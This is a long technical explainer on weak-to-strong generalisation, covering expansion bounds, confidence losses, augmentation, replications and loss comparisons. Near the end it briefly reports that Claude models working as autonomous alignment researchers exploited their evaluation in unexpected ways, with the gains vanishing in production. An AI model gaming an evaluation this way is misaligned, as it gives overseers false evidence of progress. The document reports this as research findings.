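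Class overlap, μ, limits how often augmentation changes the right answer. Let R(G) be the share of inputs for which at least one permitted augmentation changes classifier G's answer. If G* is a classifier that is always right, then R(G*) < μ. A photograph of a dog counts towards R(G*) if even one permitted augmentation turns it into something whose right answer is "cat".

### The bound and three cases

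Let e be the teacher's error rate and ā its error rate in its worst class. The theorem requires ā to be below one third, and every set up to that size to expand by a factor above 3. The c in the bound is the expansion factor or 1/ā, whichever is smaller. The student must minimise

(c+1)/(c−1) · D(G) + 2c/(c−1) · R(G) − e,

where D(G) is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the teacher. Wei and colleagues prove that a student's true error rate is never higher than this quantity. The always-right classifier disagrees with the teacher on exactly a share e of the inputs, so its score is at most 2e/(c−1) + 2cμ/(c−1). The best student scores no worse, which gives the theorem:

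student error ≤ 2/(c−1) · e + 2c/(c−1) · μ.

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of the inputs in every class.

| Expansion c | Overlap μ | Part from the teacher's errors | Part from overlap | Bound on student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 6.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| 7 | 3% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 10.3% |

With good expansion and little overlap, the student makes fewer than half as many errors as the teacher. In the last case, the bound is higher than the teacher's 10% error rate, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the student beats the teacher, though it still might.

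The bound is below the teacher's error only if μ is less than e(c−3)/(2c). For a teacher with a 10% error rate, that limit is 2.9% at c = 7 and 1.25% at c = 4. Since c cannot exceed 1/ā, which is 10 here, no augmentation can raise the limit above 3.5%. c must be above 3 because at c = 3 the bound equals the teacher's error even when μ is 0.

Stronger augmentation tends to raise both c and μ. Wei and colleagues analyze classes shaped like round clouds of points in many dimensions. Alterations within a certain small radius give an expansion factor of 1.5 for sets up to half a class. Tripling the radius gives a factor of 6 for sets up to 16% of a class, which is enough for the theorem. But classes must lie more than two radii apart to avoid overlap, so the required distance also triples. Stronger augmentation could therefore move a developer from the second row of the table to the third, raising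 the bound from 8.0% to 10.3%.

### Why copied mistakes are expensive

The proof works by counting the images on which the student and teacher disagree. Suppose the teacher labels 100 out of 1,000 dog images as cats, the expansion factor is 7, and the student is perfectly consistent. Suppose also that the student copies 20 of the wrong labels and corrects the other 80.

1. The 20 dogs have a neighbourhood of at least 140 dogs, including themselves.
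2. The teacher mislabelled only 100 dogs in total, so at least 40 of the 140 have the right label.
3. Each of these 40 shares an altered version with one of the 20. The student gives the same answer to both, so it is wrong about the 40 as well and contradicts their labels.
4. It also contradicts the 80 wrong labels that it corrected, so it disagrees with the teacher on at least 120 dogs.

A student that called every dog a dog would contradict only 100 labels, so the student in the example does not fit the labels as well as possible. By the same count, a student that copies k mistakes contradicts at least 6k labels, which exceeds 100 once k reaches 17. The student that fits the labels best therefore copies at most 16 mistakes. It corrects at least 84, which leaves at most 16 of its 100 possible disagreements for new mistakes on correctly labeled dogs. Its total is at most 32 errors in 1,000,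 in line with the 3.3% in the table.

A few copied mistakes can survive because the teacher's errors may be neighbours. Ten copied mistakes have at least 70 dogs in their neighbourhood, but all 70 could be among the teacher's 100 errors, in which case copying them contradicts no correct label.

This counting covers all possible photographs, not just those in the training set. Even in a training set of 100,000, two photographs are almost never so similar that altering them slightly gives the same picture. The student therefore has to generalise, so that learning to be consistent on the training examples also makes it consistent on the photographs in between. Wei and colleagues prove that a neural network can do this with a number of unlabelled examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, if some network separates the classes by a wide margin. Methods that directly compare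 each example with its nearest neighbours may need exponentially many.

### Errors below one third in every class

A teacher can have a low average error but a high error in one class. With ten equally common classes, a teacher that is wrong on 7% of the inputs in nine of them and 37% in the tenth has an average error of 10%, but the theorem doesn't apply. Weak teachers often don't meet the theorem's condition. With two equally common classes, a teacher with 60% accuracy must be wrong on at least 40% of the inputs in one of them.

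The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Wei and colleagues' own experiments show. They trained a teacher on one kind of image, had it label another kind, and trained students on its labels. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) supplied the consistency. It looks for the tiny change to an image that alters the student's output most and trains the student to ignore it. The accuracy on the new kind of image, in per cent, was:

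| Teacher's training images → new images | Teacher | Student, labels only | With VAT | All additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → house numbers | 35.8 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 46.8 |
| Handwritten digits → the same on coloured backgrounds | 57.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 93.8 |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 85.4 | 92.3 | 97.6 | 98.9 |
| Synthetic digits → house numbers | 86.3 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
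| Synthetic road signs → real road signs | 77.8 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 95.4 |
| STL-10 photographs → CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 67.0 |

In three of the six tasks, the teacher was wrong on more than a third of the images overall, so its error rate must also have exceeded a third in at least one class. One of those three tasks had by far the largest gain from VAT, 19.1 points, and another had the smallest, 0.3 points. The last column adds a method that helps consistency carry over to unseen images. This method also lets the student ignore the labels on some images and become more confident in its own answers there, so it goes beyond learning from a frozen teacher. All the figures are the best accuracy reached during a single run, measured on the images the researchers used to choose the training settings, so they are somewhat inflated.

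### An expansion factor above 3

The expansion condition must hold for every small set of inputs in a class, and this requirement is the part most likely to fail. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 dogs are hairless, and the teacher calls all of them cats but gets every other dog right. Its error rate is 10%, as before. No crop or colour change turns a hairless dog into a furry one, so the hairless dogs have no neighbours outside their own group, and the group's expansion factor is 1. A student that calls all of them cats can be perfectly consistent and contradict none of the teacher's labels. Calling them dogs would contradict 100 labels, so the training objective favours the teacher's mistake.

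Consistency can even spread such a mistake. Suppose augmentation links the 100 hairless dogs to 60 short-haired ones that the teacher labels correctly, and links neither group to any other dogs. A perfectly consistent student has to give all 160 the same label. "Dog" contradicts 100 of the teacher's labels and "cat" only 60, so the student that fits the labels best calls all 160 cats, adding 60 errors to the teacher's 100.

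A developer can't tell from the error rate whether the teacher's mistakes are scattered or concentrated in a mislabelled subgroup. The teacher's confidence doesn't help either if it is as high on hairless dogs as on the rest. The developer would need true labels for the subgroup, or at least a reason to suspect that it is mislabelled.

There is some evidence that ordinary image errors have enough correct neighbours. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on ten broad classes, such as dogs, trucks and fungi, and it reached 93.74% accuracy. They used an image generator so that they could search all the pictures it could produce, not only those in a training set. For each of 200 generated images per class, they searched for a similar-looking image that the classifier got wrong, and for 20% of the images they found one within a set distance. The classifier got 6.26% of all images wrong, so the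 neighbourhood of its mistakes was about 3.2 times as large as the set of mistakes, just above the factor of 3.

A student trained with VAT on this classifier's labels for 100,000 further images reached 95.69% accuracy. It corrected 67.27% of a set of mistakes that the search had found, and was more likely to correct those closer to the original image. This fits the explanation that correctly labelled neighbours cause the corrections. However, the factor of 3.2 is for all the mistakes together, while the theorem requires every subset to expand. A group like the hairless dogs could expand much less without noticeably changing the overall factor.

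The expansion factor has to exceed 3 because the labels might be wrong in the worst possible way. Wei and colleagues also prove, without using labels, that if every set of up to half of a class expands by some factor c above 1, a classifier that is consistent and uses each class often enough recovers the true classes, though not their names. Its error is at most max(2, c/(c−1)) · μ. With c = 7 and μ = 0.5%, that is 1%, compared with 4.5% in the table. On data like this, the teacher would only have to name the groups. The hairless dogs violate this condition too, because nothing in the data connects them to other dogs.

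### Few neighbours in other classes

Class overlap depends on the worst alteration that the augmentation permits, however rare it is. If one random crop in 50 shows only the lawn, and most photographs of dogs and cats have such a crop, the same patch of grass can come from a photograph of either animal. Any label for that patch is wrong for one of the animals, so that animal's photographs count towards μ. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, μ is then about 50%, although 98% of the crops are harmless. Rotating handwritten digits by up to 180 degrees makes 6 and 9 overlap in the same way.

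Read literally, the theorem therefore gives no guarantee for most strong augmentation that people use. A developer could meet the condition by limiting how much of an image a crop may remove, but this also reduces c.

### A student that minimises the worst case

The theorem requires the student to be consistent under every permitted alteration. Ordinary training with strong augmentation samples one alteration at a time, and a student can do well on nearly all of them while failing on a few. Suppose it gives the right answer on 99 of a photograph's 100 altered versions. It would look almost perfectly consistent in training with random augmentation, but the photograph counts as a failure in the theorem. VAT comes closer because it searches for a bad alteration, but only among tiny changes to the image.

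The objective also contains the expansion factor c, so a developer would need to know c to weight consistency correctly against the teacher's labels. In practice, people choose the weight by trial and error, which requires some true labels.

### A theory about the student

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relax several of these conditions. They distinguish two ways a student can surpass its teacher. In pseudolabel correction, the student makes fewer errors than the labels it trained on. In coverage expansion, it also does well on inputs the teacher did not label, such as those that a confidence threshold removed. Wei and colleagues' theorem has to count missing labels as errors, so it requires labels for at least two thirds of the inputs.

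The main change is that Lang and colleagues require expansion only of sets that the student's own mistakes and correct answers could form. Wei and colleagues require it of every small set, because their student could be any classifier. For example, the student might be a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network that represents dogs by the shape of their faces. It may be unable to mislabel hairless dogs without also mislabeling many furry ones. If the teacher mislabels hairless dogs, the student would have to contradict many correct labels to copy that mistake, so it doesn't, even though augmentation never links the two kinds of dog. As in the earlier theory of linear students, the student improves on the teacher because it cannot represent the teacher's errors.

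The student also needs to be consistent only on average, giving most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. If its answers on an input and a random neighbour differ 1% of the time, then at most 10% of inputs can get a different answer from more than a tenth of their neighbours. This weaker requirement works only if the neighbourhoods stay large even after their weakest links are removed.

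Their expansion factor is also a different quantity. Take the inputs on which both the teacher and the student are right. If these are 80% of the teacher's correct labels, and their neighbourhood contains 68% of the teacher's wrong labels, the ratio is 0.68/0.80, or 0.85. The factor c is the smallest such ratio over all the students under consideration, leaving out very small sets, and it is at most 1. Let α be the teacher's error rate in a class, which must be below one half, d the share of labels that the student contradicts, and ρ the share of inputs on which it is too inconsistent. Then, for students that don't contradict too many labels,

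student error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2α/(1−2α) · ρ.

With α = 10%, c = 0.9, d = 10% and ρ = 0, the bound on the student's error is 6.5%. A tighter but more complicated version gives 2.2%. For a student that contradicts no labels, d = 0 and the formula gives −3.5%. An error rate can't be negative, so a student that meets the conditions can't copy the teacher perfectly. In the tighter version, the student has to contradict at least 8.2% of the labels. The argument that a student gains nothing by copying the teacher perfectly therefore doesn't apply to this result.

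In the most favourable case, c equals 1. Suppose the teacher classifies web pages by the links that lead to them, the student classifies them by their words, and links and words are independent within each topic. Within a topic, the words then don't help predict which pages the teacher mislabels, so the teacher's errors act as random noise in the student's training labels. The bound becomes (d − α)/(1 − 2α). A student that disagrees with 12% of the labels from a teacher with a 10% error rate is then wrong at most 2.5% of the time.

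### Measuring expansion in film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. Their teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. It labels only 6% of the reviews. The student is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Two reviews are neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other.

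To find a neighbour with the opposite label, the researchers had one model paraphrase a review without the words "incredible" or "horrible", then had GPT-4 rewrite the result with whichever word the original had not used. For example, "an incredible burden" became "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". They trained five students on different subsets of the data and used the smallest expansion they found.

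| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error where it gives a label | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion factor | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound on the student's error there | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error there, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |
| Bound on its error where there is no label | 37% | 33% |
| Student's error there, worst of five runs | 16% | 29% |

For negative reviews, the bound is below the teacher's error, and the student corrected the teacher. For positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, and the student didn't reliably correct it: its accuracy on the labelled positive reviews averaged 69.1% across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, against the teacher's 67.1%.

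The researchers also measured expansion from the teacher's mistakes to its correct labels, the direction used in the theorem of Wei and colleagues. Their figures imply that, for negative reviews, the correctly labelled neighbours of the student's copied mistakes were about 1.4 times as common as the mistakes. For positive reviews, the ratio was only about 0.65. A more general version of the theorem requires a ratio above 1, so it covers the negative reviews but not the positive ones.

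The choice of student mattered as much as the labels. A linear classifier whose only input is which words a review contains can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". When Lang and colleagues trained one, it matched the rule's accuracy exactly on the labeled reviews and classified every other review as negative, so its overall accuracy was 50.1%. The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8%, or 89.4% when trained on true labels.

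These measurements have several weaknesses. The computed bounds omit the inconsistency term ρ. The five trained students may not include the one with the worst expansion, and checking every possible set of inputs is computationally intractable. The test also doesn't measure class overlap, because it discarded any paraphrase that a model trained on true labels placed in the other class. A developer with a frozen teacher usually has no such model. The automatic checks described earlier gave very different estimates of how many paraphrases lose their context, and at c = 7 a teacher with 10% errors can tolerate an overlap of only 2.9%.

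The rule's mistakes are also unusually easy to correct, since they depend on a single word that a paraphrase can replace. But a teacher that misreads sarcasm might label "I loved every one of its 190 minutes, especially the last" as praise. A faithful paraphrase is just as sarcastic, so the teacher will probably misread that too. As with the hairless dogs, paraphrasing links the sarcastic reviews mainly to each other, and whether the student corrects the mistake depends on whether it already represents them as similar to other negative reviews.

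### Examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, build on this theory to study which examples make correction possible. In their model, an input can contain an easy pattern, which both teacher and student can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. Suppose the teacher recognises dogs by their fur, and the student can also use their faces. When a photograph shows both, the teacher labels it correctly from the fur, and from many such photographs the student learns what a dog's face looks like. The student can then recognise a hairless dog, even though the teacher labels hairless dogs as cats.

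The number of examples that contain both patterns, which Shin and colleagues call overlapping points, therefore limits what the student can learn about the hard one. (This overlap is helpful and unrelated to the class overlap μ.) More photographs of furry dogs seen from behind would teach the student nothing about faces. In a simulation, a student with very few overlapping points learned the hard pattern poorly and could also do worse on the easy one. As the share of overlapping points rose, the student's accuracy improved steeply and approached that of a student trained on true labels.

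Their theorem applies Lang and colleagues' expansion to links between overlapping points that the teacher labels correctly and hard-only points that it labels wrongly. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 40% of the hard-only points, the expansion factor is 0.8, and the student disagrees with 40% of the teacher's labels on those points. If the student is consistent and agrees with the teacher's correct labels on the overlapping points, its error on the hard-only points is at most 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 16%.

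So besides strengthening augmentation, a developer can collect different unlabelled data. Shin and colleagues propose a method for choosing between sources of data. It treats the inputs on which the teacher is least confident as hard-only. Among the rest, it counts an input as overlapping if its internal representation resembles that of a hard-only input. It then samples most from the sources where overlapping inputs seem most common, and occasionally from the others. The method depends on the teacher having low confidence on inputs it can't classify correctly. If the teacher confidently labels hairless dogs as cats, the method won't treat them as hard-only and may not identify the furry dogs that could help correct the mistake.

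## Tests with a weak teacher and a strong student

Shin and colleagues' theory requires a student that can use patterns its teacher can't. Burns and colleagues created this situation by having small language models from the GPT-4 family label data for larger ones. The largest model in the family used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They tested methods similar to sharpening and strong augmentation. They used a new loss that made the student's own predictions more confident, whereas sharpening changes the teacher's labels, and they reworded text instead of distorting images.

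### Three kinds of task

The 22 language datasets cover ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects. Burns and colleagues turned each one into a yes-or-no task. A science question with several possible answers, for example, became separate question-answer pairs that the model had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers balanced the classes, so guessing scores 50%. They used the teacher's probabilities as soft labels.

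In the chess task, the model has to find the best move in a position. The teacher learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled each of another 50,000 with its most probable move, so these labels are hard. In the reward-modelling task, the model predicts which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred, and the labels are soft again.

With ordinary cross-entropy, the students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different margins:

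| Task | Share of the performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even for very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some narrow gaps |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

With a given teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks and less of it on chess. No single remedy worked for all three tasks. The confidence loss worked best on the language tasks. On chess, it helped to train a series of models of intermediate size, each labelling puzzles for the next, but this brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. In reward modelling, first training the student on the text of the conversations without preference labels raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points.

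### The confidence loss

Let p be the teacher's probability that an answer is correct and q the student's. The student's hardened prediction ŷ is 1 if q is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

(1 − α) · H(p, q) + α · H(ŷ, q).

The first term is the cross-entropy against the weak label. The second is the cross-entropy against the student's own answer, and it shrinks as the student becomes more confident in that answer. The weight α starts at 0 and rises linearly over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

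The sum is the same as a single cross-entropy against a mixed label, (1 − α)p + αŷ. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, with a threshold of 0.5. The push on the student's score is the difference between its output and its target:

| Training target | Value | Push on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak label | 0.300 | 0.500 down |
| Weak label sharpened at T = 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.645 down |
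| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.150 down |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.025 up |

Unlike sharpening, the confidence loss weakens the pull towards the teacher's answer when the student disagrees with it and, at the higher weight, reverses that pull. When the two models agree, the confidence loss has much the same effect as sharpening. For example, if the teacher gives 0.7 and the student 0.8, the mixed label at α = 0.5 is 0.85, which is more confident than the teacher's label.

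The warm-up gives the teacher time to influence the student. At α = 0.25, the mixed label in the example is 0.475, still on the teacher's side of 0.5. Once α reaches 0.5, the mixed label cannot fall below 0.5 on an answer the student has marked as correct, however sure the teacher is that it is wrong. With a maximum of 0.75, α reaches 0.5 after about 13% of training. From then on, the teacher can change the student's answer to a question mainly through what the student learns from other questions, since training on any question updates the same weights.

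Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each batch of 32 examples, so that exactly half of the student's predictions count as 1. Suppose a batch had only four outputs, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would harden all four to 1, and a student that reinforced these predictions could end up marking every answer as correct. The batch threshold hardens the first two to 1 and the other two to 0.

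Hardening the labels so that the student's 16 highest-ranked answers in each batch of 32 count as correct builds in the knowledge that the classes are balanced. This had little or no effect on most datasets but made a significant difference on a few. It also introduces some errors, because a random batch from a balanced dataset rarely contains exactly 16 correct answers. The number differs from 16 by about two on average, so even a student that ranks all 32 answers perfectly would get about two wrong hardened labels per batch. With unbalanced classes, the developer has to estimate the right share from the teacher's predictions. The method isn't practical for tasks with many possible answers, such as writing text.

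### Results on the language tasks

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) across the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the teacher's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 90%, the student's accuracy would rise from 67.5% to 84%. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, without using the full GPT-4 model, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of the settings they chose.

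Smaller students did slightly worse with this loss than with ordinary cross-entropy. On some datasets the loss made little difference or lowered accuracy, for instance when the teacher and student were close in size, or when larger models did worse than smaller ones even when trained on true labels.

Measurements of agreement between students and teachers suggest that the loss works as intended. The students agreed with their teachers less often than under ordinary training, mainly because they copied fewer of the teachers' mistakes. In a handful of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the teacher's labels, which it had trained on.

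The confidence loss also made it less important to stop training at the right moment. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, choosing the stopping point by true labels instead of by agreement with held-out weak labels raised PGR by 15 points in ordinary training, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss. This helps a developer who has no true labels.

### Rephrasing and other methods that failed

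Burns and colleagues also tried consistency training. The strong student rephrased each input, and an extra loss penalised it for giving different outputs on the original and the rephrased version. They found no improvement on a selected subset of the language tasks.

The experiment was preliminary and not fully tuned. It also tests only one use of rephrased text, an added loss that compares the student with itself. It doesn't show what happens when the student trains on a rephrased question with the original question's stored label, or with a live label that the teacher computes for the new wording. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) instead uses consistency to judge which weak labels are reliable.

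Methods designed for noisy labels did no better. Generalised cross-entropy, which reduces the influence of labels to which the student assigns very low probability, did not improve on ordinary cross-entropy. Adding random noise to the weak labels made the students imitate them less closely, especially early in training, but did not make the students more accurate. Stronger weight decay and dropout did not help significantly either. These methods mostly assume that errors are random, whereas a weak model's errors depend on the question.

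Two simpler confidence losses push the student's output away from 0.5 without using a hardened label. They helped when only a new last layer was trained, but were generally less effective than the main loss when the whole model was trained. They also failed with very unbalanced classes. Another loss multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result. In the example above, the products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the target is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63. This loss consistently beat ordinary training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main loss. It doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, so it could be easier to adapt to text generation.

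### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with open models. It trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on labels from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, using 25 datasets, most of them from the original study. It scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Every model scored nearly perfectly on four datasets, which left 21 informative datasets.

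The student trained on weak labels beat its teacher on all 21. The confidence loss, with a maximum α of 0.5, beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of them. A t-test, which compares the average difference with its spread, gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.079. Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, even though both tests checked only for an improvement, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

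The count of wins alone looks more convincing. If the loss made no difference, it would win on 16 or more of 21 independent datasets only about 1.3% of the time. The other two tests give weaker results because they account for the size of each difference, and the differences tended to be larger on the five datasets where the loss did worse. This suggests that the loss often helps a little and sometimes hurts by a larger amount.

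The AUC also may not have measured all of the benefit. A student that ranks all answers perfectly but marks too many of them as correct has an AUC of 1 and poor accuracy. The batch threshold might correct that fault without changing the AUC.

None of EleutherAI's other changes to the loss was convincingly better than cross-entropy. One used the student's soft output in place of its hardened prediction, which amounts to a penalty on uncertainty. Another trained the student only on examples where it was still unsure. The group also trained simple classifiers on the student's internal representations, then either dropped the 10% of weak labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions or replaced the labels entirely. Both methods did worse than ordinary training on many datasets.

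### Forward, reverse and mixed cross-entropy

Reverse cross-entropy swaps the teacher's label p and the student's output q in the ordinary, or forward, loss, which gives −Σ q(k) ln p(k). If the teacher gives "correct" a probability of 0.3, the reverse loss is 1.20 for a student that is certain the answer is correct, 0.36 for one that is certain it is incorrect, and in between for any other student. The loss is therefore lowest when the student gives the teacher's top answer a probability of 1, as it is with a hard label. Reverse cross-entropy thus acts much like sharpening, at least for a student that fits its labels perfectly.

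Reverse cross-entropy and hard labels differ when the student is confident and disagrees with the teacher. If the student's output for "correct" is 0.8, reverse cross-entropy pushes its score down by 0.14, compared with 0.8 for a hard label. At an output of 0.99, the two values are 0.008 and 0.99. Reverse cross-entropy therefore hardly changes a student that is almost certain of its answer, which also preserves what the student already knows.

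The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence equals reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy. As with forward cross-entropy, the best student under this loss matches the teacher's probabilities. A student that can't match them everywhere concentrates its probability on the teacher's most probable answers.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that a weak teacher's smaller probabilities are mostly noise, so the student should not try to match them. They also prove that the student's gain under the reverse divergence is at least as large as its misfit (here the divergence between the two models) if it adjusts only its last layer and its representations can express the true answer.

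Yao and colleagues tested the losses on two datasets of human and machine preferences between responses, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness, using GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Among the GPT-2 models, the reverse divergence beat the forward one in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat forward cross-entropy in 10. The confidence loss gave a modest improvement on the harmlessness data. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so the labels contain none of the smaller probabilities that the argument is about. Yao and colleagues warn that a reverse loss may amplify extreme noise in the weak labels.

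Xu and colleagues compared five losses on the same two datasets, with GPT-2 models and with Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. The average accuracy over six pairings of teacher and student, in per cent, was:

| Loss | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Forward cross-entropy | 95.23 | 67.36 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.93 | 68.03 |
| Confidence loss | 95.15 | 67.96 |
| Weighted sum of forward and reverse | 95.31 | 68.65 |
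| Reverse for the teacher's least confident labels, forward for the rest | 95.54 | 68.38 |

The mixed losses did better, but by small margins. With 4,000 test examples, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 0.3 points on the harmlessness data and 0.7 on the helpfulness data. The figures for the last three losses are also each the best of four to six settings, while forward and reverse cross-entropy had no settings to select from. The confidence loss beat forward cross-entropy in all six helpfulness pairings but in only one of the six harmlessness pairings.

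On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, reverse cross-entropy did far worse than forward cross-entropy. A much stronger pretrained network trained on labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier, reached 66.68% accuracy with the forward loss and 54.63% with the reverse loss. A smaller student reached 61.70% and 44.67%. This fits the earlier finding that soft labels are most valuable when there are many classes. It may also reflect slow learning, because reverse cross-entropy gives a very small gradient for classes the student rates as improbable, and with a thousand classes nearly all of them start with low probability. The mixture that used the reverse loss only for the least confident labels scored 70.03% with the stronger student, the best result of the five.

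Xu and colleagues also tested something close to the opposite of sharpening. They moved every weak label towards 0.5, in the most extreme case to a thousandth of its original distance, so that 0.9 became 0.5004. As the labels got flatter, accuracy fell quickly with forward cross-entropy but stayed high with reverse cross-entropy. They prove that, with two classes, this flattening doesn't change which student is best under reverse cross-entropy. The result suggests that sharpening could restore accuracy under forward cross-entropy when weak labels are extremely flat. It gives no reason to sharpen ordinary weak labels, which were typically well calibrated in the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

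### An adaptive weight for images

The best value of α can differ from task to task, and finding it requires true labels. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced α with a weight that the loss computes for each image. They trained students on CIFAR-100 using only the labels of weaker teachers. Across five teacher-student pairs, the teachers averaged 70.6% accuracy. The students averaged 75.6% with ordinary distillation, 76.1% with the confidence loss and 76.4% with the adaptive version, compared with 78.5% when trained on true labels. On these averages, the three methods recovered 63%, 69% and 73% of the gap between the teachers and the students trained on true labels.

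The published formula does not quite match its stated purpose, which is to let the student rely on its own prediction when it is confident. Let s be the student's probability for its own top answer and w its probability for the teacher's top answer. The formula simplifies to a weight of w/(s + w) on the student's prediction. If the models agree, the weight is 0.5. If the student gives its own answer 0.8 and the teacher's answer 0.2, the weight falls to 0.2, so a confident student's prediction gets less weight when it disagrees with the teacher. In the earlier example, the target would be 0.44, which favors the teacher's answer. If the experiments used the formula as printed, much of the gain probably came from images on which the two models agreed, where the loss makes the target more confident.

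Guo and colleagues also varied the temperature of the soft labels from 0.1 to 8 in their adaptive loss, and α from 0.1 to 0.9 in the original confidence loss. Accuracy varied less with temperature than with α. This is one of the few temperature tests with a weak teacher, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharpening, because the adaptive loss also mixes in the student's own answers.

*Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) trains a student to compare the quality of videos, using a confidence loss with an adaptive weight. The student trains on 700,000 pairs of videos in three rounds, because it would otherwise learn the errors in the weak labels.

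### Few direct tests in 2026

As of 2026, few studies have directly tested strong augmentation or label sharpening with a weak teacher and a strong student. In *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, Zheng and Teng (2026) conclude from a theoretical analysis that augmentation amplifies uncertainty when labels are noisy, which makes learning less stable and can worsen generalisation. Their theory covers noisy labels in general and does not specifically address labels from a weaker model.

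The most successful recent work concentrates on methods other than sharpening and augmentation. The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues select labels and leave their confidence unchanged. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude models working as autonomous researchers then reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production, and Anthropic describes cases in which the AI researchers exploited the evaluation in unexpected ways. These figures are for complete methods, so they don't isolate the effect of augmentation or sharpening.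 The human researchers' result does suggest that earlier methods still recover little of the gap between small open models.

### Why the results are mixed

EleutherAI suggests model size as one explanation for its weak result. It assumes that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. Under these assumptions, Llama 3 8B used about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's training compute. The original study also found little benefit from the confidence loss in this range. The estimate is rough and may be too low, because small models now train on far more text than this rule implies.

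The student's size probably matters because it affects the gap between student and teacher. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. If the student is one point more accurate than the teacher and they disagree on 15% of questions, the student is right in about 53% of the disagreements, and reinforcing its answers does almost as much harm as good. If it is ten points more accurate and they disagree on 20%, it is right in 75% of them. This would explain why the loss helped most when the gap was widest. But the original experiments can't fully separate this effect from that of the weight α, because the largest students also had a higher α.

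The student also has to know the task already. Burns and colleagues note that many of their language tasks probably occurred in the pretraining data in some form, such as questions on online forums. On many tasks, their largest models did about as well with five examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on true labels. If a student can already answer the questions, a loss that reinforces its answers lets it use that knowledge. Some of these tasks have become so easy that even EleutherAI's smallest model had a nearly perfect score on four datasets.

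A student can beat its teacher without having pretrained on the task's answers. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, which has an accuracy of 56.6% on ImageNet, to teach a classifier on top of a network that had never seen an image label. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on true labels, a PGR of 41.5%. But the confidence loss may be so effective because of prior knowledge. Xu and colleagues ran similar ImageNet tests, also with students pretrained without labels, and the loss added 1.4 points for one student and nothing for the other.

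A student's existing habits can also conflict with what the developer wants to teach. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tested this with GPT-4o mini, whose training loss outside researchers can't change. The paper approximated the confidence loss by including each question twice in the training data, once with the weak teacher's answer and once with the student's own. The student became more accurate but adopted less of the style the weak teacher was meant to teach. The loss is therefore better suited to bringing out facts the student knows than to changing how it behaves.

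Poor augmentations could plausibly explain why the rephrasing test failed. The 22 datasets include one on whether a sentence is grammatical, one on whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, and one on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Rephrasing can correct the grammar, which makes the original answer wrong, or remove the word, so that the question no longer makes sense. If the selected tasks included any of these, the consistency loss may have hurt performance on them.

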